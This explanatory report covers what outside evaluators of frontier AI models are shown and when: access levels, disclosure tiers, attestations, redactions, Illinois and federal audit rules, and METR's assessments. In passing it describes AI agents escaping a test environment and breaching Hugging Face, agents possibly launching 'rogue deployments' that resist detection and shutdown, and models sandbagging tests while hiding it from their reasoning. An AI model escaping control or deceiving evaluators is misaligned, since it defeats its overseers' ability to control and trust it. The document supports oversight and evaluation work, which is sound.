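# What information external evaluators of frontier AI models should receive, and when

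## What outside evaluators can be told about a model, and at which points

An external evaluation of an AI model is an assessment of the model, or of the safety practices around it, by people who do not work for the company that built it. These evaluations focus on frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems, which are developed by a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies test their own models and publish some of the results. Outside evaluators repeat some of those tests and design others. Increasingly, they also examine how a company trains, protects and uses a model internally.

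Most evaluations look for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into a computer network unaided, or escaping operators' control. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and which safeguards to use, and they give governments and customers better evidence than the developer's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing everything would not serve the same purpose, because many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately secret and take expertise to understand. It points to other industries, where independent auditors see private records and publish conclusions that outsiders can use.

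Outside evaluators are useful largely because they can see information the public cannot, and the developer mostly decides how much of it they see. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off contracts whose terms rarely become public, and note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

Private evaluators include METR, a non-profit best known for measuring how long a task AI models can complete on their own, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception. Government evaluators include the UK AI Security Institute and a US centre known as CAISI and later as CAISSI. Six companies have also agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor usually checks whether a company does what it has promised, while an evaluator in the narrow sense tests a model, but the jobs overlap and the term "external evaluator" covers both.

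### Access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a developer can grant an evaluator. Model access is what the evaluator can do with the model, model information is what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and the time frame is how long the evaluator has. A developer can grant a lot of one and little of the others. For example, an evaluator might have full access to a model's internals for three days and still know nothing about its training data.

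Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send prompts and read outputs. Someone testing for biological risk, for example, might ask the model several hundred questions about growing a pathogen and grade the answers. Charnock and colleagues also include in this category the model's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before an answer), versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and checkpoints, which are saved versions from some point in training. In each case, the evaluator still sees only inputs and outputs. Nobody can try every prompt, so the result depends heavily on the evaluator's skill in choosing them.

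Grey-box access gives an evaluator access to some of a model's internals. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. An evaluator who can see these probabilities, usually as log-probabilities, can write out a particular dangerous answer and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to calculate how likely the model was to give it in those words. Sampling is a poor substitute when the answer is rare. If a model gives it once in 10,000 tries, 100 tries have about a 99% chance of missing it. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on data the evaluator picks. The risk to the developer is that log-probabilities can reveal design secrets, such as the size of a model's hidden layers.

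White-box access gives an evaluator full use of the model's internals. The evaluator can read and change activations (the numbers that pass through the model as it works), use gradients (which show how a change in one part of the model would alter its output), and fine-tune the model towards an objective it chooses. For example, an evaluator might train a small detector on activations to pick up a pattern associated with lying, so it would not have to trust what the model writes. The developer can provide this access without handing over the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, by letting the evaluator work through a controlled interface or at the developer's offices.

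Model information is a separate matter, and much of it is paperwork. Charnock and colleagues divide it into four kinds and grade each from minimal to comprehensive disclosure. The two ends of the scale look like this:

| Kind of information | Minimal disclosure | Comprehensive disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and websites that the developer left out | A numerical breakdown of the dataset, the filtering steps, and controlled searches of the data |
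| Deployment set-up | The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the tools the model can use | The design of the software that lets the model act over many steps |
| Internal test results | Assertions about what the company's own tests found | Full reports, with transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave |
| Safety measures | A list of safeguards and known weaknesses | Direct use of the filters, and the data that taught the model to refuse |

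Each kind of information covers something that testing alone may not reveal. Evaluators can use figures on how much dual-use science got past the data filters to decide where to look for hazardous knowledge. Without the system prompt, they might put a model's refusal down to ignorance when the prompt caused it. They can check the company's internal results for anything they missed, and use the safety filters' error rates to see how much those filters let through. Disclosure can be minimal. In one evaluation, instead of sharing the evidence, OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

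The four kinds all concern the model and its immediate surroundings. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see how the organisation divides its computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, considers access to people more important than access to documents. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. That may be an overstatement, but an auditor given a large archive and no one to explain it can learn as little as one who is refused access.

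Time limits how much evaluators can do with whatever else they receive. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a week or less, although the European Union's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that in one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. They usually cannot design a new test, build software around the model to bring out its full ability, or repeat a failed run. Long windows also have a drawback, since the developer may keep changing the model and release something different from what the evaluators saw. The starting date matters as well as the length, because four weeks in the middle of training give the evaluator quite different things to look at than four weeks just before release.

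### What there is to disclose over a model's life

**During training**, the developer feeds the model data over weeks or months and saves checkpoints, which an evaluator could compare to see roughly when an ability appeared. The dataset, the filtering records and the first internal test results also exist by this point. There may be no system prompt or finished safety filters yet, and an early checkpoint can be a poor guide to the model customers will eventually use.

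**During internal use.** Companies use new models internally, for programming and research, before releasing them to the public. Records of this use can show what the model did with real permissions on real systems, which employees had access to it, and what the monitoring caught, none of which a laboratory test can supply. Internal use also creates risk, because a model can do damage even if it is never released. Brundage and colleagues therefore say audits should cover internal use, which an evaluation that begins shortly before release would miss.

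**In the weeks before release**, most of the material exists at the same time. The company has a nearly final model with its safeguards and deployment set-up, has test results, and is preparing its public account of them. Outside testing has usually taken place at this stage, and the US government chose it for a voluntary review of up to a month, under an executive order reported by Newsday (2026). Evaluators' findings can still change the decision to release, though the launch date puts everyone involved under time pressure.

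**After release.** Anyone can now test the product, but its safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do, and its usage limits may prevent evaluators from doing enough runs for reliable statistics. New information starts to come from customers, including how they use the model, how some of them misuse it, and how it behaves after the developer changes the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend periodic deep reviews, automatic monitoring, and extra reviews triggered by a new release or a serious incident.

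**After an incident**, the valuable material is the logs, the exact version of the model that was running, and what the staff on duty remember. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a case that shows how little of this an outsider may get. OpenAI's agents, models that act on their own over many steps, escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from seven questions settled in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from their report. The breach also did not trigger mandatory reporting. California's law defines a reportable incident narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's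 behaviour outside an evaluation.

### Staged disclosure and retained knowledge

Developers could release information in steps, since different material exists at different points and some of it is far more sensitive than the rest. Under this approach, called staged disclosure, each step depends on a condition, such as the risk the model poses, its phase of development, the trust an evaluator has earned, or what the review has found so far. For instance, a developer might begin with black-box access and a summary of its safeguards, and share the training records only if the first tests raise concern.

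Retained knowledge is what evaluators still remember or have on file after their access ends. It is a problem for staged disclosure because a developer can delay a stage but cannot reverse it. Even after the developer closes an account and collects the documents, the reviewer will remember how the training worked. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by watching others work and it isn't written down. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to another.

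### What entitles outsiders to information in the United States

Until recently, what outside evaluators were told about a model, and when, depended on what the developer agreed to. Three measures would change that. As of early December 2026, they are a voluntary pledge, a state law whose audit requirement has not yet taken effect, and a bill.

The pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) President Trump and the executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page text on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether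 the controls work, and a board committee to oversee the other three layers. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, although Trump called it morally binding.

The accord also set no dates. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Neither the four layers nor the December deadlines specify what an auditor may see, so the companies and their auditors will have to settle that themselves.

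Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to put safety and reporting duties on large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start on 1 January 2028. They apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

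The Illinois law requires the company to give its auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published in redacted form. The company may restrict note-taking and copying and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). These restrictions cover only the knowledge that an auditor retains in files. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The state also directly receives quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

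The bill is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives of both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It has not become law. On 25 November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals.

The bill would require much the same annual audit of large developers as Illinois does, with similar limits on taking notes. Its text explicitly covers access to personnel and systems as well as records. It would require more of the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain a federally licensed verification organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate, not only whether it follows its own plan. The organisation would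 get unredacted material on request, and its reviews would also cover internal use. It would report at least every six months to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time. The company could impose only narrowly tailored security rules, and the report would have to describe any material limit on what the reviewers saw.

The federal bill also defines incidents more broadly than Illinois does. Illinois counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, while the bill counts any loss of control, which might well include an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face. Federal reviewers would learn of such an event within 72 hours of when the developer has good reason to believe it happened.

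Annual audits, whether in Illinois or under the bill, happen on a fixed schedule regardless of when a company develops or releases a model. A company could train a model, use it internally and release it between audits, so the auditor would first examine it after release. Licensed verifiers would monitor more continuously, but only at the few largest companies and only if Congress acts.

### Where the disagreement lies

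There are five competing views on what the rules and contracts should provide. Developers argue for limits on what evaluators see and publish. Other writers would release information in stages as risk or trust grows. Supporters of embedded assessment want outsiders to have employee-like access throughout development. A more technical proposal is to answer evaluators' questions without showing them the secrets behind the answers, and some people would give government reviewers fuller and earlier access than private ones. These groups disagree about whether more information changes what evaluators find, how early evaluators need it, and what follows from evaluators being unable to forget what they have seen. The last two issues determine whether staged disclosure suits its purpose, because information released too late is useless to evaluators and cannot be taken back once they have seen it.

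## The developers' case for limits on what evaluators see and publish

Frontier developers invite outside evaluators in and cite their results when they release a model. They rarely argue for excluding evaluators, but they dispute how much information evaluators need. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its technical report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends "providing only the minimum information necessary" and protecting intellectual property such as training data and model weights. In the Forum's account, developers also choose when to bring assessors in and how deeply the assessors look.

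A developer can limit what an evaluator sees, or show the evaluator a good deal and limit what the evaluator publishes. Some reasons for restraint support both limits, while others support only limits on publication.

### Why developers hold information back

Some of a developer's most valuable trade secrets are easy to carry away. A training method that took a year and a great deal of computing power to find might fit in a few sentences. If an evaluator passed those sentences to a rival, the developer could sue only if it discovered the leak, and a finished model seldom reveals its training methods. Even if the developer won, a small non-profit evaluator could not pay for the loss, and the rival would still know the method. Although a contract can deter a leak, the damage can't be undone, so developers have a reason to share less in the first place. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's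 call for independent reviews* (2026), AI companies worry in particular that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to competitors.

Some secrets can leak through the model's outputs, without anyone breaking a promise. The log-probabilities that evaluators use to estimate the odds of a dangerous answer can give away the size of a model's hidden layers, for example. Just before it picks a token, a language model has condensed the text so far into a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the width of its last hidden layer. It multiplies that list by a fixed table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

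z = W h

Here *h* is the list of *d* numbers and *z* is the list of scores, one for each of the *V* tokens. *W* is a table with *V* rows and *d* columns. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. *V* might be 100,000 and *d* only a few thousand, so whatever the prompt, the list of scores is a weighted sum of the same few thousand columns of *W*.

This lets an outsider work out *d*. If *d* were 2, all the score lists would lie on a flat plane, and anyone who had two that weren't multiples of each other could build every other list by adding multiples of those two. For a real model, an outsider can collect lists from many prompts and count how many are independent, meaning that no combination of the others reproduces them. The count stops rising at *d*. Using log-probabilities instead of scores adds at most one to the count, because the two differ by one constant per prompt. Knowing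 *d*, the model's width, helps the outsider estimate the model's size and running costs.

This leak is modest, since width is a single design choice and reveals little about how the developer trained the model. A developer can also make the leak harder to exploit by returning only the few highest probabilities or by rounding them, though the evaluator loses some precision. Still, the leak shows why developers hesitate over requests that sound harmless.

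**Security.** Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work: some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Details of safeguards are an obvious example of the first kind, because the error rates that help an evaluator judge a filter could also help an attacker decide what to try. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same point about documents that describe safeguards, and asks for security guarantees from assessors who receive models with fewer protections than the released version.

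Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its public-facing systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. The incidents support the point that every organisation holding sensitive material gives attackers another target, though they don't show that any developer has lost a secret by sharing it with METR.

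The full record of an evaluation can itself be dangerous. If an evaluator shows that a model can help with a difficult step in making a pathogen, the record may include the step, the model's advice and the prompt that produced it. In cybersecurity, it might contain a working attack on software that nobody has fixed yet. This is a strong reason not to publish such records, but a much weaker reason to keep biological findings from a biosecurity specialist, who may already know more about the subject than the model does.

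Repeating a developer's tests takes time and computing power, and the Frontier Model Forum adds that few outside experts combine skill at drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. Someone at the company also has to answer the evaluators' questions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic responded to more than two dozen questions. That is a small burden for a large company, but it grows with the number of evaluators, and by October 2026 Anthropic was working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture and talking to several other organisations. The people best placed to answer may well be the ones building the safeguards.

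### What a lean arrangement contains

Together, these arguments support giving evaluators fairly limited information. Evaluators would test the model and receive short factual answers to questions that testing can't settle. Where the evidence behind an answer is sensitive, the company would attest to the answer without sharing the evidence. The company would then review the evaluator's report before publication.

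OpenAI's practice is close to this, with exceptions. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that by default it gives evaluators access to models, and information about them, that it intends to make public or put into production, and that it provides more when an evaluation calls for it. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints and selected internal results. Testers in biology and cybersecurity could try the model with and without its safeguards, and several organisations could read its chain of thought directly.

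Assessors can sometimes review the records of a developer's experiment instead of running a new one. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the big AI companies could repeat such work, so over several weeks OpenAI gave assessors details of its method and records of its test runs, and asked for recommendations. It changed the experiment in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others.

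This is good evidence that evaluators can be useful without running the model, but weaker evidence for sharing little with them, because the assessors needed a detailed account of the method to find its weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a review on paper also has limits. It can't catch mistakes in how the company ran a test, and documents describe the safeguards a company intended to build, which may differ from those in operation.

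### What an attestation can establish

In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, the evidence stayed inside the company. METR published the evaluation on 7 August 2025, and its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists it as an unpaid partnership with the developer. The evaluation centred on the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimated this at a little over two hours and argued that a model at this level was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research or by surviving outside its developer's control.

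The argument depended on things METR could not learn by testing. For example, an evaluator may read a model's chain of thought to check whether it is deliberately doing badly on a test. That works only if training has not taught the model to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning, and only the developer knows how it trained the model. METR therefore sent OpenAI a fixed list of questions, which OpenAI answered. OpenAI also attested that its internal results did not contradict METR's.

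If OpenAI's engineers had watched GPT-5 complete week-long projects unaided, the attestation would have been false, and people at OpenAI would have known it. A statement this specific prevents a company from concealing such a finding unless it is willing to lie. It also gives someone inside the company a reason to check, and others can compare the statement with internal records if those come out later. The developer reveals almost nothing secret by making it.

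A company's statement that its internal results "did not contradict" an evaluator's finding is weak evidence for that finding. A company could truthfully say this if it had run no comparable tests, or if its tests had the same flaw as the evaluator's. The company also decides what counts as a contradiction. If METR estimates two hours with a wide margin of error and an internal test gives four, one employee might call the results consistent and another might not. An evaluator could learn more from the same format by asking which internal tests bear on the finding and what result would have contradicted it.

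However well evaluators word their questions, they have to write them without seeing material that might have suggested others. An attestation can fill a gap the evaluator already knows about, but it is a poor way to find problems that nobody outside the company has thought of. It also goes out of date, because it covers only the results the company had when it answered.

### OpenAI's publication terms

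Developers can also limit disclosure by controlling what evaluators publish. OpenAI released illustrative excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in November 2025. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements and may use their work for non-commercial research, but they need OpenAI's written approval before they publish anything. The company describes this review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR's GPT-5 report went through it.

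Checking a report for accuracy gives the company more power than checking it for confidentiality. To protect confidential information, the company only needs to remove it. If the company can also withhold approval because it considers a passage inaccurate, it can contest the evaluator's interpretation, and the evaluator has to persuade it or drop the passage. The contract would allow OpenAI to use its right in this way, though nothing OpenAI has published shows that it does.

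The excerpts define confidential information broadly to include what OpenAI tells the tester, the tester's own work product and the terms of the contract. The definition also covers the outputs of any model version that OpenAI has not publicly released by the tester's proposed publication date. If the test takes place shortly before release, the tester may have only a short wait before publishing them. But if OpenAI kept the model for internal use, a tester under these terms would need permission to quote even one answer. In one excerpt, the duty of confidence ends after two years, except that trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets.

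### Tiers for biological test results

A blanket right of approval leaves each decision to the company. The alternative is to agree in advance which kinds of information may go to whom, as in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The tiers apply only to biological tests. They came out of expert discussions at the Forum, and its member companies regard them as preliminary.

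| Tier | Who may see it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, general methods, models tested, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors | Full accounts of how an attacker might cause harm, detailed methods and analysis, an outline of how testers enhanced the model |
| Private | The developer and, depending on the material, evaluators or government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test datasets |

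The tiers allow for partial disclosure. A public report could include a sample test question with the name of the virus removed. A specific weakness in a model could be disclosed to a wider audience once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Many of the experts wanted developers to publish how testers had enhanced a model's abilities, but the Frontier Model Forum found too little consensus and left this information in the middle tier.

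The tier can also depend on the result. If a model crosses a danger threshold, its developer might publish little more than the overall level of risk. If the developer concludes that the model lacks a dangerous ability, some experts want it to publish more than usual, because outsiders need to check the claim and the details are less likely to help anyone do harm. The public could then check reassuring results but would have to take alarming ones on trust. This is probably better than the reverse, since a company selling a model has more to gain from understating its dangers than from exaggerating them.

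The tiers work less well for commercial secrets. The Forum keeps training data in the private tier both to prevent misuse and to protect the companies' property. A biosecurity expert can judge whether a detail would help someone build a weapon, but the company itself, which has a stake in the answer, will usually judge whether a detail would help a competitor.

### The dispute of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. According to their account, as summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish,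 Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on.

Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all its work with evaluators, and that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and publications. But it confirmed that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details, and that reviewers can say when it has made large cuts.

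The companies and evaluators were also discussing ways to prevent leaks. Reuters mentions having company employees observe embedded evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second measure directly addresses the fear about rivals. Observation could harm the evaluation more, because staff may be less candid about a safety problem when a colleague is in the room. A separate person with knowledge of past dealings said that the information a company considers most valuable can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge risk, a difficulty that neither measure would remove.

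Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Сизов (2026) reports the terms of publication in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, communications with lawyers and information about model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

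### What METR's Frontier Risk Report could publish

METR had already tried letting companies control which of their evidence it published without letting them control its conclusions. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public report, but they had no right to approve the report itself. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication, and made small edits for accuracy or added information in response to their comments.

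METR used this material to judge whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against efforts to detect it and shut it down. According to the report's summary statement on redactions, the companies had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

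METR acknowledged that the companies still had influence. Any of them could have left the pilot without public notice at any point before approving its information for publication. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and the companies removed some interesting supporting details that did not meet this standard. METR relies on good relations with the companies, so it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

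A company can influence a report it has no right to edit, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be careful even when no contract requires it. METR's candour helps readers allow for this, but they can't tell which claims an evaluator that didn't need the invitation would have made.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026

METR had much more access to a single company in its next large assessment, which examined whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The public saw only part of the evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

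METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. One published basis for the estimate is an index of combined benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's rate of progress had risen by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

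Readers can see from the benchmark figures how much the answer depends on the method, and a sceptic can argue for the lower end. Readers can do much less with the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the narrow categories it described in October, perhaps because the work had begun two months before that announcement.

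Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is stronger here than in most evaluations because METR was investigating what makes AI research go faster. If METR had published a full answer, every other developer could have learned what to copy, which might have increased the risk that the assessment was meant to measure.

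The redactions also made METR's conclusion unusually hard for readers to assess. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. When informed people can read the same evidence differently, the conclusion depends on judgment, and outsiders can't assess that judgment without seeing the evidence. Readers would have lost little by taking METR's word for it if the evidence had pointed clearly one way.

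Anthropic published a risk report in August and gave METR a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a companion review, compares what the two versions said about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and shows what readers of the public version alone can miss. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

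The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it omitted how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was about which side it fell on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, and also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An arrangement that gives evaluators little more than short factual answers could omit the same kind of information, and an evaluator who had seen only the published sentence would have had little reason to object to it.

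### When a redaction matters

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, offers a standard for judging redactions in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but as far as possible should not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. Readers should get enough evidence to form their own view, which would also let them judge the evaluators and make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

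Cotra accepts that companies will redact intellectual property and that no report will be completely transparent. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the investigation of the breach, which published its methodology but not the prompts or code behind the analysis. Cotra nonetheless thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as the investigators can. If so, outsiders can check a report even when the company has a right to redact it, though much depends on what the company removes.

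Some redactions take almost nothing useful from the reader. Removing the name of a virus from a sample question protects the public and has little bearing on whether readers can tell if the test was good. An exact figure for computing power can often be replaced with a range, and customer data is rarely needed to judge how dangerous a model is. Other redactions remove the reader's reason to believe the conclusion, even when they protect a genuine secret, as seems to have happened in much of METR's November assessment. Showing that a redaction protects a real secret therefore doesn't settle whether the published conclusion still deserves confidence.

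The proposed remedy is for the evaluator to state whether each redaction is material, meaning whether the conclusions depend significantly on the redacted information. METR had the right to do this in both November publications, and it put a redaction summary at the top of each. Financial auditors do something similar when they qualify an opinion because they could not examine part of a company's accounts. The FRONTIER Act's rule on reporting material limits would create a related legal duty.

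Readers can use a statement of materiality to judge how much to rely on a conclusion, but they can't tell from it alone whether the missing evidence would make them more or less worried. METR's November assessment also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what was redacted. The evaluator also decides what is material, and may want to stay on good terms with the company. Agreeing on the categories of redaction in advance, as Anthropic and METR did in October, leaves less to negotiate once the findings are known.

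The remedy also weakens the developers' wider case. An evaluator has to read the redacted material to judge whether a redaction matters. Someone who received an attestation instead of the evidence can't do that, unless a technical arrangement such as a secure enclave can test the hidden data for them. The strongest arguments for restraint, that disclosure could spread hazardous findings or speed up competitors, apply mainly to publication, where the material reaches everyone at once. A developer that wants the public to accept heavy redactions needs an evaluator who has seen the unredacted version, so it has to loosen some of its limits on access.

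## The case for releasing information in stages

Some researchers agree that evaluators need non-public information, but doubt that every evaluator needs all of it for every model. They want developers to disclose more when the stakes are higher. Most reviews would stay fairly quick and cheap, and developers would share their most sensitive material only for models that might cause serious harm.

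The saving could be considerable. A company may release many versions of a model in a year, most of them little different from the last. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more. If a company released ten versions in a year, giving all of them the deeper audit would cost at least $10 million, while giving one the deeper audit and the other nine the limited one would cost about $5 million. Large developers can afford either, but they would have more trouble finding enough auditors, because a team that spends three months on a trivial update is unavailable to audit a new model during that time.

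Starting with less also limits what can leak, which matters because a developer can't undo a disclosure.

### Four things a stage can depend on

A developer that discloses information in stages needs a rule for when to move to the next stage, based on risk, phase of development, trust, or progress within a review.

Risk is the most common basis for deciding how deep a review should be. A model with no dangerous capabilities beyond those of older models would get a light review, while one that might help someone make a pathogen would get a much deeper one. To apply this rule, the developer needs some measure of risk before the review begins, such as scores on quick tests or the computing power used in training.

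A phase-based rule would release information as the model develops. Evaluators might see test results from early checkpoints during training and details of the safety filters once the company has built them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes a common two-stage pattern in which developers assess a model's capabilities first and its safeguards second, and outsiders can help with both. Evaluators need a filter's error rates to judge the safeguards but have little use for them when measuring the model's raw abilities.

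If access depends on trust, a new evaluator might begin with black-box access and receive internal documents after handling a few reviews securely. This is a reasonable way to protect against leaks. But the developer decides whom to trust, and it may more readily trust evaluators who have given it favorable reviews. Basing trust on independent security checks would reduce this risk.

Evaluators can also receive more information as a review progresses. If black-box tests produce a worrying answer, the evaluators might ask for the company's transcripts on the same subject. Each request then has a reason that both sides can discuss. Some evaluators might also prefer to finish their own tests before reading the company's results, so that those results don't influence them.

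These rules can conflict. Suppose a company hires a biosecurity group it has never worked with to test a potentially dangerous model shortly before launch. The model's risk is a reason to share a lot, but the group has no record of keeping secrets, and its tests haven't found anything yet. A company that hasn't already decided which consideration comes first will probably decide under deadline pressure.

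### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues put risk first. In January 2026 they proposed three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box access, checkpoints, chain of thought, a version without refusal training, filters switched on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients and raw token scores, fine-tuning towards a chosen objective, full use of the filters |
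| Training data | Excluded sources, dual-use topics included, subjects covered in fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing | A detailed breakdown of the data and how the company selected it |
| Deployment set-up | System prompt, tools and permissions | Configuration of tools and data connections, settings used when the model runs | Design of the software that lets the model act over many steps |
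| Internal test results | Assertions about what the company found | Detailed descriptions of the methods | Full reports and transcripts, tests of the safeguards |
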